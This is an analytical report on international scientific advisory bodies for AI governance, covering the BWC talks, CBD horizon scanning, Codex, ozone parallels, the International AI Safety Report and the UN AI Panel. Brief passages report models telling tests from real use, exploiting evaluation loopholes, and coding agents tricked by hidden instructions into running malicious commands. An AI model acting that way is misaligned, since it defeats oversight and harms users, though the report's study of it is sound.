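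Governments have since agreed on much of the design. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account by Richard Guthrie, who has long reported on these talks, covers the August 2026 session in Geneva. Delegates there agreed that the mechanism's Review Group would report to members every year, that each five-yearly review conference would receive a compilation, and that the mechanism could set up working groups for a fixed time. Members had accepted much earlier that the experts would serve as individuals.

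Other points remained open:

- Delegates had set aside the question of when the new bodies would need consensus, and what role the annual meeting of members would play.
- The United States was the only delegation not to join a consensus on wording about the geographical and gender balance of the experts.
- Nobody had settled what should happen if an expert failed to declare a conflict of interest.

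By the end of the session, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft report, formally or informally. The talks may not have been that close to success, because agreement on each paragraph is provisional until members accept the whole report, which also covers sensitive subjects such as verification, export restrictions and technical cooperation. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. In the formal meeting, some delegates withdrew support for text they had accepted informally.

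The group had five working days left, scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, before its mandate expired. It is due to report to the 2027 review conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without an agreement the whole process could implode.

The chair of the talks cited recent reports that AI had helped to design viruses not previously seen in nature. A standing board could examine such a claim and advise members how concerned to be. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommends that the experts contribute on their own initiative as well as respond to governments' requests, which would leave room for horizon scanning.

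### Scanning under the biodiversity convention

In 2022, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) created a formal process for regular horizon scanning, monitoring and assessment of new developments in synthetic biology, which applies engineering methods to the design and alteration of living things. CBD's *Synthetic biology* (2024) describes the steps, which start with gathering and organising information and then move to assessment. The members agreed to run the process for only one period between their conferences, with support from a multidisciplinary expert group.

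The expert group identified the integration of AI and machine learning into synthetic biology as a subject for closer assessment. EBSA's *Keeping pace with synthetic biology* (2026) describes a forum whose contributors thought the most striking change since 2023 was the merging of synthetic biology with AI and automation. They pointed to "biofoundries", facilities that use AI to design, build and test biological systems with much less human involvement. Civil society participants wanted to separate hype from evidence and to ask who would benefit.

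At their next conference, in Colombia in 2024, members noted the outcomes of the scan in a decision published by the CBD. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024), in *COP16*, complain that the decision did not explicitly continue the scanning and that some participants had tried to abolish the process altogether. They wrote for Third World Network, an advocacy group that wants stricter assessment of synthetic biology. Members did continue some of the work, without clearly committing to regular scanning, by creating another expert group. Its mandate, according to the CBD's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026), included identifying the benefits and the possible positive and negative impacts of the latest technology.

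The argument resumed in Nairobi in the summer of 2026, when the convention's scientific body prepared a draft decision for the next conference. The draft published by the CBD uses square brackets to mark disputed wording, including a paragraph recognising the importance of horizon scanning and another that would create an expert group covering AI and computational biology. Delegates also could not agree whether to call for a precautionary approach or one that was both precautionary and "science-based".

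Egypt, Russia and Costa Rica supported continued scanning as a way to keep members informed, according to Third World Network. Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* emphasises that many delegates defended case-by-case assessment based on scientific evidence. Target Malaria, which develops genetically modified mosquitoes, has an interest in the outcome. The two approaches are compatible in principle, since a scan can identify a technology before there is a product to assess. In a negotiation, however, a country that develops such products may worry that listing the technology as an emerging issue will become a reason to restrict it.

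The members' conference in Yerevan that October adopted a decision on synthetic biology. Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* lists the decision among about 50 agenda items but does not describe how members settled the dispute over scanning.

Sutherland's annual conservation scans do not need permission from governments, which is probably part of why they have lasted, but they have no formal place on a conference agenda. The biodiversity convention gave its scan a formal place, but also gave a group of governments the power to stop it.

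### Separating the risk from the standard

Food regulators handle this tension by having different bodies estimate the risks and make the decisions. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies established in the 1960s, adopts international food standards, and separate expert committees provide it with risk estimates. Countries may set other standards. But under world trade rules, a country that follows Codex is presumed to be acting lawfully, while a country with stricter rules may have to justify them scientifically. A Codex standard can therefore have legal consequences even for a government that voted against it.

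The dispute over ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, shows the division at work. The expert committee relied on a study in which 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight had no observed effect on volunteers' hearts. It divided this dose by a safety factor of 50:

67 / 50 = 1.34,

and rounded the answer down to an acceptable daily intake of 1 microgram per kilogram. The Codex commission then had to decide how much of the drug to permit in meat. In 2012, after years of argument, it adopted limits by 69 votes to 67.

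The vote let governments disagree about the standard without asking the expert committee to change its estimate. Some opponents disputed the science because the study had only six volunteers, but others objected to any use of drugs to promote growth, an objection that an expert committee has no special authority to settle.

The separation is never complete. A factor of 100 instead of 50 would have halved the acceptable intake, and choosing between them means judging how cautious to be. Under Codex's rules, the people who set standards should therefore agree guidelines for such choices with the assessors in advance. The US National Research Council's 1983 report on risk assessment also favoured a clear distinction between the two tasks, but did not conclude that they always needed separate organisations.

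An AI regulator could divide the work in a similar way. One body could estimate how much a model increases a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen, and another could decide how large an increase to allow. Developers now do much of both jobs. If independent assessors made the estimate, the decision would be easier to criticise. But the assessors would have no equivalent of the 67-microgram dose to start from, since nobody has established a level of AI capability that is harmless for every user.

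### How the conditions for success compare with AI

Ozone diplomacy had several advantages that help explain why its advisory system worked. This explanation comes from looking back at one success, so the advantages are better treated as reasons for caution than as a formula.

Governments could count CFCs by the tonne, and scientists could check the total in the air. The nearest quantity for AI is the computation used in training, but it is much more loosely connected to harm. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it, while two models trained with equal amounts of computation can differ in their abilities and safeguards. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an outside observer cannot easily tell what is running inside them, and there is no equivalent of air sampling that would detect a dangerous model.

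A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont alone produced about a quarter, and its 1988 promise to stop making them improved the prospects for a complete ban. AI is fairly similar in this respect, because a few companies build the most capable models and only a few can make the most advanced chips. The resemblance weakens once a developer publishes a model for download, because anyone can then copy it, whereas every new tonne of CFC-11 requires chemicals and equipment. The illegal foam industry in China also shows that concentration among the original producers does not prevent smaller ones from appearing later.

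Substitutes made the cuts affordable, and some companies expected to profit from selling them. Methyl bromide illustrates how the politics change when users think the alternatives are worse. AI has substitutes for some purposes, such as a specialised medical model in place of a general one. But companies and governments value general models for the same broad abilities that make them risky, so they cannot simply switch to a harmless product that does all the same things. Better safeguards might eventually serve the same purpose as substitutes, if they removed a danger while keeping most of the usefulness.

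The ozone panels also advised parties to a treaty that those parties could tighten. No comparable AI treaty exists, so even a unanimous international panel would have no binding limit to propose changing. Signing a treaty would not by itself secure a role for scientific advice. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still trying to add scientific advice half a century after it took effect, and they have to bargain over it alongside older disputes. Negotiators of an AI agreement would probably find it easier to include the panels, a duty to review the rules and a way to adjust technical limits from the start than to add them later.

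Under the Montreal Protocol, richer countries also pay into a fund that helps developing countries replace the controlled chemicals. The fund gave them a reason to join a treaty about a problem they had done little to cause. An AI agreement might need a comparable offer, such as access to computing power or help with testing, before countries without leading AI companies would accept limits on what they could build.

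## The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report series and has the final say over its wording. No treaty established the series, and no government approves its text. This makes the reports much faster to produce than those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but it also lets governments take part without committing to any of the experts' conclusions.

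### From Bletchley to the second report

The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The EU and the 29 countries represented there, including the United States and China, agreed to support a "state of the science" report on the most capable AI systems. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the task to summarising existing research and identifying priorities for new work, without recommending policies.

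Three months later, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules of procedure. The government said it had taken inspiration from bodies such as the IPCC. It planned an interim version for spring 2024 and a full version for the end of the year, but the full version was a month late.

| Date | Publication | Summit or subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | AI Seoul Summit |
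| January 2025 | First report | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| February 2026 | Second report | AI Impact Summit, Delhi |

The Logic, a Canadian business publication, called the interim report "the world's highest-stakes literature review" and took its message to be that the AI field was moving very fast in an unclear direction.

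The team added the Key Updates because the field was changing too quickly for one annual report, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025), reviewed a year of developments in managing AI risks.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) released the second full International AI Safety Report on 3 February 2026. It covers research published before December 2025. No further edition or Key Update seems to have followed.

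### A text the chair controls

Under the 2024 rules, the chair decides the scope, appoints the writers and settles the final wording. An advisory panel of experts, nominated by governments and international organisations, meets at least twice per report to comment on drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to consensus. If they fail, the chair decides, and members who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

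A government's nominee can therefore record an objection but cannot remove a sentence. If the climate panel had worked this way in Berlin in 2014, countries that objected to the emissions figures could have added a footnote, but the figures would have stayed in the summary.

The second report had 33 writers, including two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to the advisory panel, to 24 senior advisers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate.

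According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a web page introducing the first report, neither industry nor government had any influence over the report's content. This is hard to take literally because the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, as of July 2025, included France's national coordinator for AI, the chief scientific adviser of the British department responsible for the report, and Sony's chief technology officer. It would be more accurate to say that none of them had a veto. The climate panel publishes review comments with the writers' replies, but the 2024 rules do not require the AI report's secretariat to do so, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what a company or an official asked for.

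Bengio's office often describes the report as backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In practice, this means they nominated experts to the panel. The second report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. A negotiator could not hold a government to the report's findings the way climate negotiators can with an approved summary.

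The design also ties the report to one person's reputation. Bengio has long warned that AI could be catastrophic. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he argued that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI, as they did with nuclear weapons. He was speaking as a researcher, which makes him an issue advocate in Pielke's terms. Readers may not separate that role from his work as the report's chair, where he acts as an honest broker.

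The choice of contributors provides some protection. The second report's writers included Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, and its senior advisers included his colleague Arvind Narayanan. Both are well known for doubting that AI will transform society quickly. But the chair chose them, and another chair could leave such skeptics out.

### How the report handles disagreement and thin evidence

Bengio and colleagues list the gaps in the evidence on each topic. They distinguish well-documented harms, such as those from AI-generated media, from risks that researchers know mainly through theory, modelling or laboratory studies. They also mark many references from AI companies with an asterisk, which helps readers judge how much a passage depends on developers' own accounts.

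The International AI Safety Report presents conflicting results well in its discussion of AI's effect on productivity. Many studies find that people work better with AI, but in one recent study, experienced programmers believed that AI was making them more productive on complex tasks when it was slowing them down by 19%. The report calls the overall evidence inconclusive. It is less informative about jobs. According to the executive summary, some economists expect new jobs to offset losses and others expect large falls in employment and wages, but the summary doesn't indicate how many hold each view.

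The report's conclusion on loss of control has stayed the same, although the evidence for it has changed. In January 2025, the first report's summary described a broad consensus that existing systems could not escape human control. Experts disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the consequences would be severe.

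The 2026 report still judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities. It also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Because the judgement rested partly on such tests, it deserved less confidence than in 2025, although its wording had barely changed. The climate panel's confidence terms would have made this easier to see, because the report could have kept the finding and given it a lower rating.

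Publicity for the report also leaves out some nuance. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) announced that AI could complete some software tasks that take a programmer multiple hours. The report's own list of key developments gives about half an hour. The figures use different standards of success. The best systems succeeded 50% of the time on tasks lasting just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes.

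### Four scenarios for 2030

The second report also includes four scenarios for AI in 2030. The OECD developed them from expert views and evidence on current trends, and worked with Bengio's team to fit them into the report. The analysis starts from three inputs to AI progress (computation, better algorithms and data) and considers what might slow their growth or reduce the benefit from that growth. Each scenario describes what AI systems can do, how they reached that point and a historical parallel.

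| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | How it could happen | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with substantial help | Current methods reach fundamental limits, perhaps because investment or computing power runs short | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can handle longer tasks but struggle to learn new skills | Methods improve gradually and investors see lower returns | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
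| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many month-long digital tasks | Inputs keep growing and new algorithms overcome present weaknesses | Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and revise their own strategies | Major breakthroughs, with AI contributing more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing, which improved at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 |

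In these scenarios, AI ranges from an unreliable tool to a substitute for a human remote worker. The OECD considers all four plausible but assigns them no probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues report little expert consensus on which is most likely. A minister should not assume that the two middle scenarios are the most likely just because they are in the middle.

The report includes probabilities from a pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. Even 8% is high enough to plan for, given how little time governments would have to respond.

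Small differences in a trend can also produce very different results by 2030. The writers assume that the length of software task a system can complete 80% of the time doubles every seven months. Starting from half an hour, its length after *m* months is

0.5 × 2^(m/d) hours,

where *d* is the doubling time in months. After four years, a doubling time of seven months gives about 58 hours, or roughly seven working days. A doubling time of four months gives 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work. The writers' projection was at the slow end of the range that the UN Panel cited five months later.

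Neither number measures how much useful work AI would do. The test tasks leave out much of what makes real projects difficult, such as incomplete information and coordination with others, and 80% reliability would be too low for many employers.

The report also contains two different projections of the computation used to train the largest models. One passage suggests 125-fold growth by 2030, and another suggests roughly 3,000-fold. At fivefold growth a year, reaching the first figure would take three years and the second about five, so the projections may have different starting points. A slower review would probably have caught the discrepancy.

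### Objections to the scope

The first report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second drops these as separate subjects and focuses on "emerging risks", which arise from the most advanced AI capabilities. Bengio explains in his foreword that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements the work of the UN Panel.

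This is a reasonable division of labour, provided somebody else covers the rest well. But it also weakens the report's legitimacy. People in many countries already experience biased systems and intrusive data collection, and their governments may see a report on emerging risks as a product of richer countries' concerns.

The report does cover present harms, including fraud, sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks and the early effects of AI on jobs, so the objection that it ignores them goes too far. It also describes unequal performance. In one study it cites, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

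It is stranger that the second report has no section on the concentration of power, since the foreword by India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists it among the subjects covered. Bengio told Transformer that the use of AI to entrench monopolies or political power gets less attention than it deserves.

The report also mentions benefits in healthcare, science and education without assessing them. A government in a region where fewer than 10% of people use AI may be as concerned about missing those benefits as about the risks. The omission can be defended on the grounds that governments at Bletchley asked for a report on capabilities and risks, and that weighing risks against benefits would bring the writers closer to recommending a policy. Governments that want to weigh the two will need evidence on benefits from elsewhere.

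### A British host and a small community

The UK commissioned the report, holds its copyright and provides most of the staff who run it. The secretariat for the second report had nine people from the UK's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the chair on whom to appoint and coordinates edits after the panel has commented. The AI Security Institute also tests AI models, so it helps run a report on a field in which it produces evidence.

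In early 2025 the UK government promised to provide the secretariat only until the participants agreed on a suitable long-term international home. A year later the secretariat was still in London and Montreal. The Conservative government that set up the arrangement lost power in 2024 and its Labour successor kept it going, which is some evidence that it is sturdy. A single host also makes it easier to hire people and meet a deadline, as the climate panel's budget disputes show. But the host government could end its support without asking the others.

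The report's writers also come from a fairly narrow range of regions and organisations. Of the 33 writers of the second edition, only one, Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, appears to have had an employer outside Europe and North America. At least five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the draft, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also employed one of its writers. One writer worked for Epoch AI, a research group whose estimates provide some of the report's main figures on computation.

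Some of the people involved in the Safety Report also work on other assessments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2026), published by the World Internet Conference in Beijing, has China's nominee to the Safety Report's panel as its first author and Malcolm Murray, who led a chapter of the Safety Report, as a contributor. Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel. Agreement among these bodies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

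In the report's defence, relatively few people know this research well, and excluding everyone who holds another role would remove much of the expertise. The overlap with the Beijing publication may be useful because it keeps Chinese and Western researchers in contact. Appointing more writers from other regions would be a better remedy than removing experienced ones. The climate panel's author teams show that a technical assessment can have a much broader mix.

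### The United States stays out of the second report

In July 2025, the advisory panel included a nominee from the United States, a senior lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The second report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), lists 29 nominating countries, along with the UN, the OECD and the EU, but not the United States.

Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. He gave no reason, and the Department of Commerce did not answer questions about it. American officials may have objected to the content or wanted to avoid international commitments. The timing is circumstantial evidence for the second explanation, because the administration had announced a month earlier that it would leave the IPCC and many other international bodies.

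The decision did not delay the report, because the rules do not require any country's consent. The report still drew on American expertise, with researchers at Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helping to write it and the largest American developers reviewing it. The loss is mainly political, because the United States is home to most of the leading AI companies and its government now has one less reason to treat the findings as a shared starting point.

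### How summits and governments have used it

The report's clearest use so far has been at summits. Organisers presented the interim report in Seoul and the first full report in Paris, and the second full report was background for the Delhi summit. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* describes a discussion in Delhi between Bengio, ministers and other experts. One speaker, Alondra, explained that the report is deliberately limited to what researchers know. Before the summit, Bengio told Transformer that he expected no treaties from it but hoped for informal coordination.

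Researchers and officials have also used the report to decide what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* combines research proposals from the Safety Report with other recent lists of priorities. Participants from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society then commented on several drafts. Bengio and three of the Safety Report's senior advisers sat on the 14-member steering committee, so this was partly people using their own work. But it did bring the report's evidence gaps to the attention of people who can fund or carry out the research.

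Panel members are also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries. The secretariat translated the first report's executive summary into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. In Kenya, speakers presented the second report at Daystar University, and The Standard covered the event for a national audience in *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. Evidence that a government changed a law or a budget because of the report is much harder to find.

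## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The Safety Report depends on a British commission and the judgement of one chair. The UN Panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, which also appointed its 40 members. Neither the report nor the panel needs a government's approval for its content, so the UN mainly adds a different way of choosing the experts and a guaranteed audience for their work.

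### Proposals for a global panel

France and Canada announced plans in December 2018 for an international panel on AI, modeled on the IPCC. This became the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 founding members launched in June 2020. The partnership ran expert working groups on practical projects, but most countries did not belong to it and it never regularly assessed the science. It merged its work with the OECD's in 2024.

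Interest in a panel returned in 2023, after ChatGPT brought AI to the attention of heads of government. In July, Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and several colleagues proposed a commission to build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. In October, Suleyman and Schmidt called for an AI equivalent of the climate panel, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI governance. That body recommended a scientific panel, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

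In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued that the UN should run a broad assessment of AI with governments closely involved, while independent scientists continued a faster, narrower report on the risks of advanced AI. They thought the narrower report could lose speed, focus and independence if the UN ran both.

The UN advisory body published its final report, "Governing AI for Humanity", in September 2024. It proposed an annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could help with development goals, and extra reports when new risks emerged. In the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation adopted the same month, governments committed to creating a panel but left its design for later.

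The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested giving politics a formal place in the drafting, through an advisory council that could amend a report's wording by a two-thirds majority. The council would also approve the final text, by consensus if possible and by two-thirds if not. Governments did not adopt this design. It would have prevented a few countries from blocking everyone else, which is a problem on the climate panel, but a two-thirds majority could still have removed an accurate sentence.

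### What resolution 79/325 requires

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. Its text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is only four pages long. The main rules are these:

- The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may be a UN employee.
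- The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees. The General Assembly then appoints them.
- Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.
- The members choose two co-chairs from among themselves, of whom one must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. They may also choose as many as three vice-chairs.
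- The Panel produces one summary report a year, which must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive. It may add thematic briefs when it considers them necessary.
- The Panel presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year.
- The UN provides a secretariat from existing resources. States, companies and foundations may contribute money, provided the contributions are public.

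The resolution sets no procedure for writing a report or settling disagreements among the members. Tony Oweke explains this omission in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and play a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the Panel. Negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague text.

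Member governments, meeting in plenary, decide the rules of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES. The UN Panel's members have to write their own rules, which gives them more freedom than IPCC scientists have, but future members could change those rules.

The Panel's mandate excludes military AI, and negotiators made this exclusion more explicit over successive drafts. In an early draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the preamble mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Global Digital Compact. The next draft applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the United Nations draft of 17 July extended it to the Panel's activities. The final text kept that wording.

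The line is hard to draw, since an AI model that finds flaws in software is useful to a bank, a criminal and an army. The Panel interprets the exclusion as covering autonomous weapons and the malicious use of chemical and biological technology so far as it concerns the military. It can therefore assess whether AI would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether AI would help a state's weapons programme do the same, even though much of the evidence would be identical.

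The resolution also leaves the Panel's future uncertain. The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. By then the Panel should have published only one full annual report, and its members will have more than a year left to serve.

### Choosing the 40 members

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* about the Panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, so about one applicant in 65 was selected. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* states that the work is unpaid, which may have deterred people whose employers would not give them time for it.

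Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight are from African countries. The group includes computer scientists, specialists in health and education, a philosopher of technology and a journalist, a much wider mix than a typical AI safety project would have.

Nationality is only a rough guide to perspective. Adji Bousso Dieng counts as Senegal's member but teaches at Princeton, and Hoda Heidari counts as Iran's but teaches at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. Researchers who have moved abroad may still know their home countries well. But the limits on nationality and affiliation still allow many members to work at American universities, as long as too many don't work at the same one.

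At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize and co-founded the news site Rappler. Bengio was already chairing the Safety Report.

### The appointment vote

The General Assembly would normally have appointed the members by consensus, as it had adopted the resolution. The United States instead asked for a recorded vote, which took place on 12 February 2026:

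| Vote | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 117 | Including China, Russia and US allies in Europe and Asia |
| Against | 2 | Paraguay and the United States |
| Abstained | 2 | Tunisia and Ukraine |

The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no position. Some delegations may have wanted to avoid a dispute with the United States, but small delegations also miss many votes.

The United Nations meeting report *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate as calling the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate or stifle technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

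The resolution contradicts the second half of that objection, since the Panel cannot set rules or even recommend them. The first half is a disagreement about what the UN is for. A government could also reasonably worry that an official scientific assessment will shape later rules, as the ozone panels' reports did, although there is not yet an AI treaty that the UN Panel's findings could be used to tighten.

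Supporters of the Panel mostly pointed to countries' unequal access to expertise. AP (2026) reported Guterres as saying that the Panel would let countries engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, wanted those countries to have a fair role in shaping AI governance. China asked the Panel to make capacity-building a core issue. The EU and several other countries said the Panel's legitimacy would depend on its scientific excellence and independence.

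Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained from the vote on its members because of one nominee. Its delegate said that the expert nominated by Russia had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly was voting on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject one without withholding support from the other 39. Voting on a single list preserves the Secretary-General's balance of members and prevents countries from striking out each other's nominees, but it also makes a well-founded objection to an individual difficult to act on.

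The United Kingdom made the most practical request, asking the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

### A report in three months

The Panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The members had worked on it for three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The first comprehensive report is due in time for the second Dialogue in May 2027.

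The members had full discretion over the content. They describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous", and nobody has to endorse every point. But the report does not identify where members disagreed. The Safety Report's procedure is better in this respect, because members of its advisory panel can put objections in footnotes.

The Panel's account of the process mentions no outside review before publication. It presents the preliminary text as a foundation for later, wider consultation with external experts. Publishing before consulting was probably the only way to meet the date of the Dialogue, but several mistakes suggest that the text suffered for it. The executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy is more careful, saying that roughly 60% of employment in the United States was in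 jobs that had not existed in 1940. The list of places where governments and developers meet misnames the Global Partnership on AI as a "general purpose AI partnership". The reference list includes the 2026 Safety Report twice, under different numbers.

None of these errors affects a main conclusion. But the first is in the part ministers are most likely to read, and an outside economist would probably have noticed it.

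### The main findings and the gaps

The Panel organises its findings under seven headings:

1. AI science, advances and trajectories.
2. Uses in science, health, education and agriculture.
3. Economic implications.
4. Security, systems and the environment.
5. Human rights, information and democracy.
6. Culture, personal autonomy and child safety.
7. Management, governance and reliability.

The most prominent warning from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that AI is improving faster than people can measure or control it. AI agents make both harder because they can act with little supervision. The Panel reports that attackers who hid instructions in documents or code tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. It concludes that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and calls the shift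 to agents a step change for governance.

The Panel also found that countries differ widely in their ability to influence AI. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The United States also had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. The Panel therefore thinks that giving people access to chatbots will not close the gap between countries. A government that relies on foreign models may have little control over their safeguards or whether they work in local languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

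The third main finding is that the benefits of AI depend on how people introduce it. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without AI, and those with a version designed to give hints did 127% better. Despite their better practice results, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot underperformed when researchers later assessed them. The hints reduced this harm.

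The evidence is weaker where the Panel compares countries. It notes that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel treats the contrast as evidence that institutions change AI's effects. That is plausible, but the American figure covers only one age group in selected occupations, so some of the difference may come from which workers each study included.

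The Panel lists seven gaps in the evidence, including whether productivity gains in single tasks will add up across an economy, what will happen to jobs, and how much AI raises the risk of non-state groups causing a pandemic. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found little evidence on how well they work. It also warns that most economic research covers rich countries, large firms and formal employment, so the results may not apply where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

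The report usefully admits these gaps, but it lacks fixed terms for expressing confidence, such as those the climate panel uses. Readers can see that the evidence on pandemics is thin, but they cannot easily tell whether the Panel is more confident about voter persuasion, job losses or loss of control.

### How independent the Panel is

Governments have little direct power over what the Panel writes. According to the UN's FAQ, the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and the members have promised not to take instructions from any government. But governments appointed the members and may reconsider the Panel's mandate within two years, so the members have some reason to avoid offending a large bloc. Still, the Panel's report criticises the concentration of AI in American and Chinese companies, which suggests that the most powerful states did not edit it.

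Oweke recalls that member states were unwilling to give the job of secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. UN agencies compete for mandates and money in this field, and governments wanted several of them to share the work. In practice, the head of that office, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including three from UNESCO. Three people from the UN University helped with editing and drafting, and answered to the Panel on content.

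That last arrangement is a sensible safeguard, but some passages in the report suit the UN because they concern projects that would enlarge its role. The Panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. It also suggests that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres may help poorer countries. Both passages move towards recommending a policy. The members may sincerely hold these views, and Ressa, Bengio and their colleagues had the final say. Published drafts and comments would show where the passages came from.

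The publicity for the report overstated the science. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) quoted Gill as saying that the report's findings on inequality were "independently verified, and impossible to set aside", but the Panel's job is to synthesise existing research, and it did not repeat the studies.

Oweke counts four members, or one in ten, whose main jobs are at large American technology firms, which is fewer than many critics might expect. The UN Panel could benefit from them, as the ozone treaty's technology panel did from its many industry experts. But readers cannot tell which parts of the report those four members worked on.

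Interests outside the large companies matter too. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he set up to develop safer AI, so he has a professional stake in how governments see the dangers of current systems. His views are well known, but most readers know nothing about the interests of the other 39 members.

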